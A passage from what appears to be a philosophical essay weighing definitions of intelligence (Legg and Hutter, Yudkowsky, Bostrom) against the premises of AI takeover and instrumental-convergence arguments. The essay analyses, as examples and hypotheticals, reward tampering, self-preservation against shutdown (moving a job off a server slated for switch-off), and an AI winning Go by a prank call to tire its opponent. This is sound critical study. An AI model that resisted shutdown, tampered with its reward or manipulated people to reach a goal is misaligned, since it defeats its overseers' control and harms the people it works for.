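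The choice of reference machine can greatly distort the score. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2008) proved that for any environment, one can build a reference machine that gives it half the weight. On this machine, the one-bit program "1" runs the favoured environment. Programs that begin with a few zeros and then a 1 do nothing, and every other environment needs a long string of zeros before its usual program. With ten or more zeros, all the other environments together have less than a thousandth of the weight. If the favoured environment is a chess match against a strong opponent, Deep Blue moves from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top. Hibbard concluded that the measure needs a constraint on which machines are allowed.

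Seven years later Hutter helped make the case against the formula much stronger. He had designed AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run and that gets the highest possible score. AIXI starts by treating the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ as the probabilities of being in each environment, revises them as observations come in, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Its initial beliefs therefore depend on a reference machine too. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) built reference machines that give it disastrous initial beliefs. Under their "dogmatic prior", AIXI starts out nearly certain that any departure from some chosen policy leads to "hell", which is zero reward forever. While it follows the policy, it observes exactly what it would if there were no such threat, so it never finds out that the threat is empty. It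 departs from the policy only when it expects almost no reward from following it. If the policy is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI does that and gets fewer bits right than it would by guessing at random.

An AIXI with such beliefs can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an ordinary version of the measure. One can also change the measure instead of AIXI's beliefs, by putting nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, and agents that start with a different action score close to 1. With a suitable machine, any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective".

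Dominance, which needs no weights, cannot rank policies here. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy dominates another across all computable environments. Wherever two policies first act differently, some environment gives full reward for one action and none for the other, and another environment does the reverse.

These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say they should count as unnatural, but it is hard to find a principle that excludes them. One could require that an acceptable machine and some standard machine each be easy to simulate on the other, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily all machines simulate one another, but the probability distribution his method required does not exist. The problem also arises without contrived machines, since one extra bit on two programs reversed the ranking in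 the toy case. Under the formula, choosing the weights means choosing a language, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint applies to that choice too.

### No free lunch

Giving a finite number of environments equal weight, to avoid favoring any of them, fails because it can give every agent the same score. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, suggests why. It states that all optimization methods perform equally well on average over all finite problems. Hibbard proved a version for intelligence measures. He considered environments with a finite number of states that never return to a state they have left, and gave all environments of the same size equal weight. Every agent's score is then the average of the possible rewards.

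The proof works by pairing environments. Suppose one environment gives a reward of 1 for pressing a red button in a certain state. The set also contains a twin that is identical except that this press gives a reward of 0. An agent can't tell which of the two it is in until it has pressed the button, and it will never be in that state again, so it can't use what it learns. For every environment in which a clever choice gains reward, there is another in which the same choice loses as much, so the agent can learn nothing about the future from past experience.

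Bruce Edmonds argued from the no-free-lunch theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answered that the theorem assumes equal weights for all environments, which their formula doesn't use. Their reply is sound, but it means that an agent is general only relative to some collection of worlds in which the past is a guide to the future.

This limit does not protect people from a capable machine, because the world they share with it is of that kind. Hibbard notes that the physical universe probably never repeats a state exactly either, because of the second law of thermodynamics, yet people predict it quite well by noticing that new situations resemble old ones. He therefore proposed describing environments by programs of limited length in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, so that environments resembling the physical world would count for more.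 He holds that a measure's usefulness depends on how well its weights reflect the world in which people formed their idea of intelligence.

### Keeping the sentence without the formula

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worried about AI takeover, worked on the case for an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves or their successors. They did this work at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In their *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, they had already endorsed Legg's informal definition, but they said they did not mean to endorse his mathematical version, because it covers only agents that maximise reward.

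Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) objected to the formula in a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. It measures performance only on problems where the goal is to receive reward, and they also wanted to cover goals about the state of the world. They also objected that it separates the agent from its environment, as if the agent's computation didn't take place in a physical world and use up physical resources.

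A machine that wants reward differs from one that wants whatever the reward tracks. This is a problem for anyone who defends the formula by saying that reward can stand for anything a system values. Suppose a machine receives a reward signal for each paperclip it makes. If it wants only reward, it may do best by tampering with the signal, a failure that AI researchers call wireheading. A machine that wants paperclips to exist has no reason to tamper, since a false count produces no paperclips. The two machines could behave identically in every test that gave them no chance to tamper. Even if this defense of the formula succeeded, it would not answer the objection about separating the agent from the world.

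MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), a post by Muehlhauser, uses the history of self-driving cars to defend basing a serious argument on an informal definition. People disagreed about whether "self-driving car" covered a car that followed a buried cable, or a 1995 vehicle that crossed the United States and drove itself for 98.2% of the way. Engineers made progress anyway, because they could measure accident rates, speed and how often a car got stuck. The comparison is fair as long as the argument depends on clear cases, but it doesn't help an argument that depends on which of two closely matched systems is more intelligent.

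In a footnote to its post, MIRI sketches a way to make the definition more precise by giving more weight to goals and environments that people care about. Doing science would count for more than painting abstract art, and success in the solar system would count for more than success inside a black hole. (The post also includes Yudkowsky's requirement of efficiency, which Legg and Hutter had rejected.) Such a measure would no longer be universal, and its weights would openly reflect human concerns. That is an improvement for the risk arguments, which are about what happens to people.

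### Foresight, opponents and aims

C2 is the claim that a system can tell which means serve its aims. An agent needs this ability in Legg and Hutter's example of a game with a playground slide. At step $k$, the agent can rest at the bottom for a reward of $2^{-k-4}$ or climb the slide for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down at the next step and receives $2^{-(k+1)}$, more than five times what it would have received by resting twice. An agent that looks only at the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from the occasional random move. An agent that looks two steps ahead climbs to get the larger reward. Success in many environments like this one would be good evidence for C2.

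Other environments require no foresight. In the coin game, the best guess is the one with the highest immediate reward, and some environments give full reward whatever the agent does. Suppose that environment 1 in the toy case needs only quick reactions, while environments 2 and 3 resemble the slide. A scores higher than B in the second language, even though B is the agent that plans. Anyone who uses breadth of success to defend the convergence argument therefore has to show that the successes depended on looking ahead.

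Legg and Hutter also accept that an agent could succeed without reasoning. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses perfectly by looking up every answer in a gigantic table, and they would call such a machine intelligent if it succeeded widely enough. Leike and Hutter add that a program could get nearly the top score by memorising AIXI's first moves. These cases are a problem for anyone who thinks intelligence requires understanding. They matter less for the convergence argument, because a machine whose table listed an effective means to every end would be as dangerous as one that found those means by reasoning, although such a table would be far too large to build.

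The formula gives much weaker support to T1, the claim that a system's abilities exceed those of its opponents where it matters. In the toy case, B beats A in environments 2 and 3 whatever the language. If A and B were rivals in environment 3, A's higher score in the second language would not help it. The problem is worse in the actual world, because a program that described a world with power grids, markets and armies would presumably be long. A length of 1,000 bits would give that world a weight of $2^{-1000}$, so an agent could lose every contest with people there and its score would hardly change.

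Legg and Hutter doubt that humans would score very highly, since much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses. They suggest that some machine-learning algorithms might not be far behind. A program could then have more universal intelligence than any person without threatening anyone. It may also be worse at a practical task than a specialised system. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard remarks that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because Google's self-driving system, unlike AIXI, starts out knowing a great deal about roads. AIXI would do better than Google's system in environments unrelated to driving.

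An agent with a very high score would have to learn quickly in unfamiliar surroundings, so it is reasonable to expect that it would learn about this world too. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because learning well in simple environments may not carry over to a complicated one. The informal definition is easier to use in T1, because "a wide range of environments" can mean the ones in which people and machines would compete.

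Neither version establishes C1, that the system has aims about the future. In the formula, the environment supplies both the goal and the reward. An agent that wins at chess because a test rewards winning may show great ability and still have no aims once the test is over. Legg and Hutter concede that the physical universe contains no rewards for particular agents, and that a more accurate model would include a separate goal system that interprets what happens and rewards the agent accordingly, but they omit it for simplicity. The convergence argument depends on what that goal system contains, and on whether it gives the machine aims beyond its current task.

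The formula also can't represent a threat to an agent's aims, though it can represent the agent being switched off, as an event after which no more reward arrives. It treats the agent as a fixed rule that turns past observations into actions, and nothing in an environment can rewrite that rule. Even a perfect score would therefore not show whether the agent would try to keep its aims unchanged, which is one of the means listed in C3.

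## Yudkowsky's definition: the power to steer outcomes

Yudkowsky starts from the agent's own preferences, which Legg and Hutter's formula leaves out. In a series of blog posts in October 2008, he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". On this definition, an intelligent system can get the world into states it ranks highly, in many different domains and without enormous resources. Muehlhauser and Salamon adopted the definition in their 2012 paper on the intelligence explosion.

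### Counting optimization in bits

*Optimization power* is Yudkowsky's measure of how small a target a system has hit. His post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) explains how to calculate it. The calculation requires a ranking of all possible outcomes by the system's preferences and a way to measure the size of a set of outcomes. If the number of outcomes is finite, counting them is enough.

The measure is the negative base-two logarithm of the share of all outcomes that are at least as good, by the system's own ranking, as the one it achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example. If someone achieves the second best of eight outcomes, two outcomes are at least that good, counting the one achieved. The share is 2/8, or 1/4, and $-\log_2(1/4) = 2$, so the achievement is worth 2 bits. The best outcome would have been worth 3 bits and the worst 0. Each extra bit halves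 the share, so a one-in-a-million target is worth about 20 bits and a one-in-a-trillion target about 40. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because most real achievements are far less likely than that. Shuffling the letters of a book at random, for example, would take vastly more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

Outcomes are rarely all equally likely, so the 2023 post replaces counting with probability. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of outcome $y$ if the system does nothing, or takes some default action. The optimization power of reaching outcome $x$ is then

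$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y),$$

where the sum covers every outcome $y$ that the system ranks at least as high as $x$. Two bits now mean that the default chance of doing this well was one in four. If an action could lead to several outcomes, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by how likely the action makes each one.

To illustrate what the number measures, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. A car that turned at random would almost never reach the airport, so the arrival is strong evidence that somebody is steering.

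A careless choice of ranking can make anything look like an optimizer. If a coin is tossed 30 times, the exact sequence that comes up had a chance of one in $2^{30}$, so someone could claim that a hidden mind wanted that sequence and credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute preferences to a system only if doing so lets us predict or describe its behaviour more briefly than we otherwise could. A coin that always lands heads doesn't qualify, because "it always lands heads" is as brief as "it wants to land heads".

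Unlike Legg and Hutter's formula, this rule provides a test for C1, the premise that a system has aims about the future. A strong chess program passes, since a spectator who can't predict its moves can still predict that it will win. But the aim the test reveals, winning the current game, need not extend beyond the current task.

### Breadth and efficiency

Yudkowsky did not equate intelligence with bits of optimization power, because a system as narrow as Deep Blue can score many of them. His definition also includes the term "cross-domain", which refers to the ability to learn new domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work. A person who has watched both can imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. Yudkowsky accepts that the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a mind that optimizes in every possible universe. He describes the domain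 of human intelligence as orderly universes whose processes are not too complicated.

Nobody knows how to measure breadth in this sense, as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, acknowledge in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think we can still recognise that some systems are broader than others. Deep Blue could not play checkers, whereas a variant of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, also excelled at chess and Atari video games. They advise asking how much a system can learn rather than how much it knows. In their example, Alice moves to a new town and memorises the way to the shops and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic, and perhaps lay out the streets of another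 town.

Yudkowsky made the other addition, efficiency, because of natural selection. Natural selection produced the bee and the beaver, so it works across domains, but it finds good designs only by trying them on living creatures. By his figures, it has had 3.85 billion years and $10^{44}$ experiments, and he thinks human engineers would have done overwhelmingly better with the same resources. To avoid ranking natural selection alongside people, he suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. MIRI later gave the same reason for including efficiency, using the example of two agents that shape the world equally well, though one needs far more resources.

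Breadth again raises the question, left open by the parody of supersized machines, of whether a machine's abilities will rise together. The reference article *General intelligence* proposes that different abilities share much of the same hidden mental work. Someone who knows about the brain can see that forging metal and commanding a ship both need tactics organised in layers and movement that corrects its own errors, though an ancient Greek would have seen little in common between them. If humans have better machinery than chimpanzees for such shared subproblems, that would explain why humans can both land probes on Mars and prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

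Whether a machine that can do one task can also do another then depends on how much work the two tasks share. A program that can drive blue cars can very nearly drive red ones. The article also concedes that the opposite can happen. People once seriously predicted that superhuman Go would require general AI, and they were wrong. Neither Spearman's finding about test scores nor the comparison of humans with chimpanzees shows that a machine with some of these abilities will have the rest.

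### A push from outside the domain

Yudkowsky argues that breadth matters strategically because a narrow optimizer, however strong, loses to a small amount of optimization from outside its domain. Kasparov lost at chess to Deep Blue, which examined hundreds of millions of moves a second. Had he been free to use any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table. A kick takes very little optimization compared with grandmaster chess, but Deep Blue had no model of feet or tables and could not have stopped him.

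Yudkowsky agrees with people who say that a tiger can eat you however smart you are, but only if you are thrown naked into a pit without warning. Given time to prepare, you can come back with a tank or poisoned meat. A tiger is still harder to deal with than an asteroid. If engineers knock an asteroid off course, perhaps just by painting part of it black so that sunlight pushes it differently, it will not correct its path. A tiger follows its prey when the prey runs or dodges, and waits under the tree when the prey climbs one. But the tiger can steer only in situations that evolution prepared it for, which do not include being fed poisoned meat.

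*General intelligence* applies the idea to AI. AlphaGo searched only among legal moves for a way to win at Go. But the final position in a real match also depends on how well the human opponent slept. A more general system with the same aim might work out that tired people play badly, that phone calls wake people up, and that some internet services can place calls. It could then win by making a prank call the night before. Because planning across domains includes finding means that nobody listed as moves, this example is stronger support than a high score in Legg and Hutter's environments for C2, the premise that a system can tell which means serve its aims.

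The lesson about narrow opponents holds only under certain conditions. Kasparov could not have kicked Deep Blue and kept playing, because IBM's staff and the organisers would have stopped him. An outsider with one good idea may fail against a narrow system guarded by capable people, just as the person in the pit fails against the tiger for lack of time and equipment.

The same lesson can also favour people, because it works against whichever side has a weakness the other can exploit. Easwaran expects AI systems to keep some serious weaknesses. If one of these concerns something people can still do, such as cutting the power to a building, people may be able to use it against the machine. The takeover argument therefore requires a machine with broad enough abilities to foresee such moves or to have others guard it against them, though it need not be the better optimizer in every domain.

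### Where the number misleads

*Measuring Optimization Power* concedes that nobody can calculate the exact number of bits for most real problems. It treats the number as an ideal against which to compare practical methods, but the ideal also has faults.

One difficulty comes from the default. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that produces the best world you can imagine and one that produces a taco. By this measure, pressing the first shows vastly more optimization power, although both presses take the same finger movement. Using realistic default probabilities helps with some cases, since a taco is less likely to turn up in a desert than in Berkeley. The commenter replies that working out what would have happened by default is most of the problem, because it requires knowing which things are easy and which are hard, and that is close to what the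 measure was supposed to determine. The airport example has the same difficulty. To estimate how likely the car was to arrive without steering, one has to imagine a driver who turns at random while everything else in the world stays the same.

Another fault is that a small target can be easy to hit. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), a reader called Toby compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ. Only two sequences qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a nice song. Many more sequences qualify, so success is worth fewer bits. Yet the second task is much harder, while a few lines of code solve the first. Yudkowsky replied that the first looks easy because people see the short program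 at once, and that someone who could only submit guesses and hear whether each was right would find it the harder of the two. He is right about blind guessing, but intelligence is largely the ability to do better than blind guessing, so with this reply he concedes that bits don't measure how much intelligence a task takes.

The ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4 to an agent, and each has a default probability of one third. A safe plan always gets 3. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so the plan scores $-\log_2(2/3)$, or about 0.58 bits. A gamble gets 0 or 4 with equal probability. The outcome worth 0 scores nothing and the outcome worth 4 scores $-\log_2(1/3)$, or about 1.58 bits, so the gamble averages about 0.79 bits. That is more optimization power than the safe plan has, even though the gamble's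 expected value is 2 and the safe plan's is 3. An agent that maximised its optimization power would choose the gamble and, on average, get less of what it wanted. The safe plan would still score 0.58 bits if its outcome were worth 0.1 or 3.9, because the order of the outcomes would be the same.

Values as well as ranks could presumably repair this, and in August 2023 the writers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* investigated what such a repair would look like. They listed six requirements that a good measure should meet:

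- Small changes in the probabilities or the values cause only small changes in the score.
- Multiplying all the values by the same positive number changes nothing.
- Adding the same number to all the values changes nothing.
- A plan whose expected value equals the default's scores zero.
- A plan with a higher expected value gets a higher score.
- If a plan chooses at random between two others, its score is the corresponding average of theirs.

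The two requirements about adding and multiplying are needed because a scale of values, like a temperature scale, has no natural zero or unit. The writers proved that any measure meeting all six requirements is expected value, rescaled so that the default scores zero. In the example, the default's expected value is $7/3$. If the unit is the gap between the best and worst outcomes, which is 4, the safe plan scores $(3 - 7/3)/4$, about 0.17, and the gamble scores $(2 - 7/3)/4$, about −0.08. This order is correct, but the scores add no information beyond expected value. A cleverer choice of unit might still produce something interesting, though the writers took their result as fairly strong evidence against that.

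Giving up one of the requirements avoids the problem. Yudkowsky's measure fails the first, fourth and fifth. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who worked at MIRI, suggested dropping the sixth and scoring a plan by the smallest change to the default probabilities that would achieve an equally good expected value. By the writers' measure of change, the safe plan gets about 0.14 bits and the gamble about −0.02. The AI researcher Alex Altair defends using rankings alone. He thinks that optimization just means movement up an ordering, and that only agents choosing between uncertain results need to know how much better one outcome is than another. This may be a good way to divide up the subject, but any machine that plans a takeover will have to choose between uncertain results, so the risk arguments are about agents of that sort.

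However, the arguments do not need the number, and Yudkowsky's examples suggest that it would be a poor guide to danger. He imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. If both settings were equally likely, forcing the switch into the right position takes one bit. Beating Kasparov at chess takes many more bits, even though much less depends on it. Kasparov's kick would also have won with fewer bits than Deep Blue used. A total count therefore can't be used to predict which side will win a contest or to judge how much depends on it.

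T1 requires the machine to be better than its opponents at reaching the outcomes they are fighting over. Yudkowsky and Soares now put the case in these terms. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, they imagine a brother who is better at composing and a sister who is better at writing novels, and agree that there may be no way to tell who is smarter. But they say it would be silly to insist that the two were equal if she were better at two thousand things and he at one. They write that their book does not depend on assigning an "intelligence level" to ChatGPT, humans and fruit flies, only on the claim that AI will eventually surpass people at skills of immense practical importance. This claim is close to dominance with a few exceptions, and none of the faults in the formula undermine it. It does not specify which skills those are or what follows from having them.

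### Intelligence and power

If intelligence means getting what one wants, it may be hard to distinguish from power. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the economist Robin Hanson asked how Yudkowsky's measure differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another reader suggested that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys an iPhone benefits from the engineers' cleverness without having it.

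The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel returned to the problem in May 2026 in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. When Patel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, someone asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. By the same reasoning, Patel writes, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel grants that such people are competent and clever, but that isn't what anyone pictures when they hear "superintelligence". If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people don't have the most of it, and physicists don't run the world.

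Yudkowsky answered Hanson's question the next day. He wrote that optimization power measures raw impact, while intelligence is how well you use the resources you have. If two equally intelligent sides compete, the wealthier will usually win. Stalin had the army, police and industry of a huge state, and once we divide what he achieved by those resources, he no longer looks like the cleverest person in history.

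Hanson objected that dividing optimization power by resources makes little sense, and Yudkowsky came up with an example that supports the objection. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, yet the second is probably much better designed. In a blind search, each extra bit halves the target and so doubles the number of tries needed. Going from 40 bits to 80 would therefore take about a trillion times as many tries, whereas the second mind used only twice as much computing as the first.

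Hanson preferred an economist's production function, which describes how much output a system gets from each combination of inputs. Yudkowsky doubted that it would work for minds. Economists can compare unlike inputs by their market prices, but an essay that draws on a thousand memories uses no interchangeable units, and a mind far more powerful than the market might value everything differently. He called his own division "handwaving" and said he might have to settle for a *partial ordering*, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. One system would count as more intelligent than another if it did better with the same resources. Like dominance, that comparison needs no total, but it cannot rank two systems that use different resources, as people and AI systems usually do.

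Stalin's case also depends on when one starts counting. If his authority over the Soviet state was a resource, he should get little credit for what he did with it. But he was a cobbler's son who had to acquire that authority. Dividing his results by the few resources he had in his youth makes him look more intelligent. A better answer is that a single success shows little about ability. Many ambitious revolutionaries tried to rise, and someone was likely to end up in charge. The 2023 definition averages an action's score over everything it might have led to, and most people who started out like Stalin did not come to rule a country.

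Breadth also helps distinguish intelligence from authority. *Three Notions of "Power"* compares Louis XV of France with Benjamin Jesty, an English farmer. Jesty had noticed that milkmaids who caught cowpox did not catch smallpox, and in 1774 he infected his wife and children with cowpox to protect them. Louis XV died of smallpox the same year. Although he commanded armies, he could not order his doctors to provide a cure they did not know. Still, rulers can often hire or order others to solve problems for them, so breadth and authority are not fully independent.

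Patel's account of where power comes from is harder to answer. Patel argues that Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government he leads as legitimate. Games such as Go and Diplomacy reward strategic reasoning in isolation, but power in the world depends more on having the trust and authority to make many people cooperate. Patel claims that training models to be very good at coding and other economically valuable tasks does little to make them powerful, but doesn't deny that an AI could seek power or have a politician's skills.

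In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer a simpler version of this objection, that charismatic politicians and pop stars do better than nerds. They reply that charisma is also a product of the brain. By "intelligence" they mean whatever separates humans from mice, which includes the skill of moving a crowd to tears. Their reply works against a narrow definition of intelligence, but it doesn't account for sources of power outside a leader's brain, such as a government's legitimacy.

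Their comparison with mice does weaken Patel's evidence in another way. Humans differ much less from one another than from other animals, so luck and social position can easily decide which of them becomes powerful. A much larger difference in ability might matter more. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky makes this point by asking how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund.

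Patel also accepts that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but a country with many people like him built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism, rather than a single AI to outthink the world. A reader of the essay replied that thousands of copies of one model could form such a group, with a physicist's understanding and a politician's instincts in the same system. The two views differ on how people might lose control, and neither implies that people will keep it.

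Given this objection, anyone who makes the takeover argument must use "intelligence" in the same sense for T1 and T2, or the argument is invalid. If the word means raw optimization power, then T2, the step from superior abilities to control of resources, is true almost by definition. But then showing that a model writes better code or makes better plans can't establish T1, since a model can do both and control nothing. If intelligence instead means making good use of resources, such tests are evidence for T1, but T2 becomes a claim about the world that needs its own support. Bostrom tried to provide that support by listing the abilities that would let a machine gain control of institutions.

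Efficiency matters less to the takeover argument than to the definition, because an inefficient system that defeated people would be no less dangerous. Such a system with an enormous data centre could have more impact than an efficient one with a laptop, so a government assessing the danger would want to know what computing resources a system has.

### Steering without thinking

Yudkowsky had already described a device with great power over outcomes and no intelligence. The *Outcome Pump*, from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If its owner sets it for heads and tosses a coin, it will land heads, because the device resets time whenever the coin lands tails. The device makes some physically possible futures more likely and others less likely, without planning or understanding anything. It breaks down if the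 chosen outcome is too improbable.

In the story, the owner's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The owner points the device at a photograph of her and sets it so that a reset becomes less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and flings her body far from the centre, which satisfies the setting, but she is dead. The device also has an Emergency Regret Button, and its designers have made a reset almost certain in any future where someone presses the button. As the owner reaches for it, a burning beam falls and kills the owner.

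Yudkowsky wrote the story to show how complicated human values are and how hard they are to put into a wish. In a note added in 2024, he complained that people were misreading it as a claim about what an AI could not understand, and pointed out that there is no AI in it. But the story also shows that a device can be dangerous without thinking. The falling beam looks like a machine defending itself against being stopped, which is one of the means in C3, yet the device never works out that the button is a threat. It only selects hard for futures in which nobody presses the button, including some in which the owner is unable to press it.

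C2 is therefore stronger than the convergence argument needs. The argument applies to any process that reliably finds effective means, whether or not it reasons about them. But the Outcome Pump is imaginary because its tries use no time or resources. A real search that picks at random needs about $2^b$ tries to hit a $b$-bit target, which becomes infeasible well before $b$ reaches a few hundred. Natural selection does better because it builds on its successes, and without any thought it has produced viruses that disrupt whole societies, but it is slow. A machine that had to reach difficult goals within years would need some way to rule out most possibilities without trying them. Efficiency therefore matters to the risk arguments as a condition for getting dangerous results in practice.

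### Prediction and steering

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares no longer measure intelligence in bits or divide by the resources used. They write that intelligence is about two kinds of work, "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering it". Their supplement *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* adds that anything that does this work counts as an intelligence, whatever is inside it. They compare the term to "engine", which covers rockets, electric motors and hamster wheels because all of them turn some other form of energy into motion. The stock market does the work of predicting share prices, and the chess program Stockfish does the work of steering on a chessboard.

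Yudkowsky and Soares separate prediction from steering because only prediction has a standard that applies to everybody. Predictions can be checked against what happens, and there is a good way to score uncertain ones. Suppose a system thinks an event is 80% likely. If it earns credit in proportion to the probability it gave to whatever happened, honest reporting earns $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.8, so the rule rewards overconfidence. (The supplement gives the first figure as 0.64, leaving out the second term.) If the credit depends on the logarithm of the probability, honest reporting does best. Logarithmic scores also add up, so predicting the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground earns the same total as one question or as two. Systems that improve under this rule come to make similar predictions.

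Skill at steering outcomes does not determine which outcomes an agent pursues. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled and want opposite things. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which they summarise as saying that anything pursuing some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities or behaves as if it had probabilistic beliefs and a set of values. Evidence can correct the beliefs, but nothing comparable corrects the values. More data and computing power may therefore make a model's predictions more accurate without bringing its aims any closer to what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares note that part of steering carries over between aims, since one can teach people to drive without knowing where they want to go.

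This version suits the risk arguments better than the 2008 one. C2 needs both prediction, to tell what each action would lead to, and steering, to choose among the results. C1 is about which outcome a system steers toward, and the new wording makes it clear that predictive skill, however great, doesn't determine that outcome.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes the opposite complaint, that including steering in the definition of intelligence assumes the conclusion. Every sufficiently intelligent system would then shape the world by definition. But an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict commute times but cannot clear traffic. According to the article, steering also requires feedback, memory, actuators and persistent goals.

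This is a fair warning about the word. Anyone who shows that a model predicts well, calls it intelligent, and concludes that it steers has made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that very good prediction requires steering. To predict the physical world better, a system may have to design an experiment, notice halfway through building the apparatus that it needs stronger magnets, and change its plan. Even choosing what to think about next involves some steering. The argument makes a purely passive superhuman predictor less plausible, at least in fields where the data don't yet exist. But looking for stronger magnets shows only that a system can pursue a subgoal within a task. Whether it would also resist being switched off, or gather more resources than the experiment needs, depends on which outcome it is steering towards and on which means are useful for reaching almost any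 outcome.

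## Bostrom's definition and the argument for instrumental convergence

Bostrom's argument that some means serve almost any end is the best known, and it starts from a narrower definition of intelligence than Yudkowsky's. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is instrumental reasoning, the ability C2 is about. Steering outcomes takes more, because a system can work out the right plan and still lack the money or access to carry it out.

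The definition leaves out much that people associate with a fine mind, including rational preferences. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a twinge on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan flawlessly around his odd preference, and predicting his behaviour requires knowing how well he plans. The definition also allows ability to vary across domains, since Bostrom adds that an agent could even be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain".

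Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He treats the two as axes of a graph, and a critic such as Kelly could object that this makes intelligence a single quantity. But the thesis works equally well for profiles of abilities, more or less any of which could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses the thesis to argue that great ability does not guarantee benevolent goals, and neither does a long list of abilities. Thinking in profiles also clarifies his caveat that a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold a complicated goal. A system with no grasp of human feelings can't aim to make people happy, however good it is at chemistry.

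The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. He compares pursuing them to filing a tax return. People have no drive to file, but they do it because not filing would get in the way of their other plans.

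All five instrumental goals have exceptions. Software that can copy itself has little reason to protect one particular copy. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of others. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need to be intelligent itself, and the sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain after it settles on a rock. Collecting resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to use them or has equally strong rivals.

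### What the four steps require

Suppose a company gives an AI system a simulation to finish by Friday, and a technician plans to switch off its server on Wednesday. To get from C1 to C4, the system needs an aim that lasts beyond Wednesday, a model of its own situation that includes running on that server, and enough foresight to see that a shutdown on Wednesday means no results on Friday. What it foresees must also affect what it does, perhaps by making it move the job to another machine.

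If any of these is missing, the argument fails for this case. If a system aims only to produce good output for the next minute, what happens on Wednesday doesn't affect its goal. A system that doesn't know where it runs can read the maintenance notice without connecting it to the simulation. Deep Blue similarly had no model of the table it stood on. A forecaster can predict what will happen without using its predictions to decide what to do.

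In a familiar setting, a system can rely on learned habits instead of a model of itself. A program trained on Pac-Man can learn to avoid ghosts because games ended early when it touched one, even if it has no model of itself as a program. But that training does not prepare it for a technician who might shut it down.

Many other assumptions can be dropped without weakening the argument. The system doesn't have to value its own survival, since its reason for staying on comes from the simulation. It doesn't have to reason in words, or at all, if some other process reliably finds the means, as the Outcome Pump did. It also doesn't have to be good at preventing a shutdown. A system that is bad at persuasion might send the technician an unconvincing message, but that would still be an attempt to protect itself.

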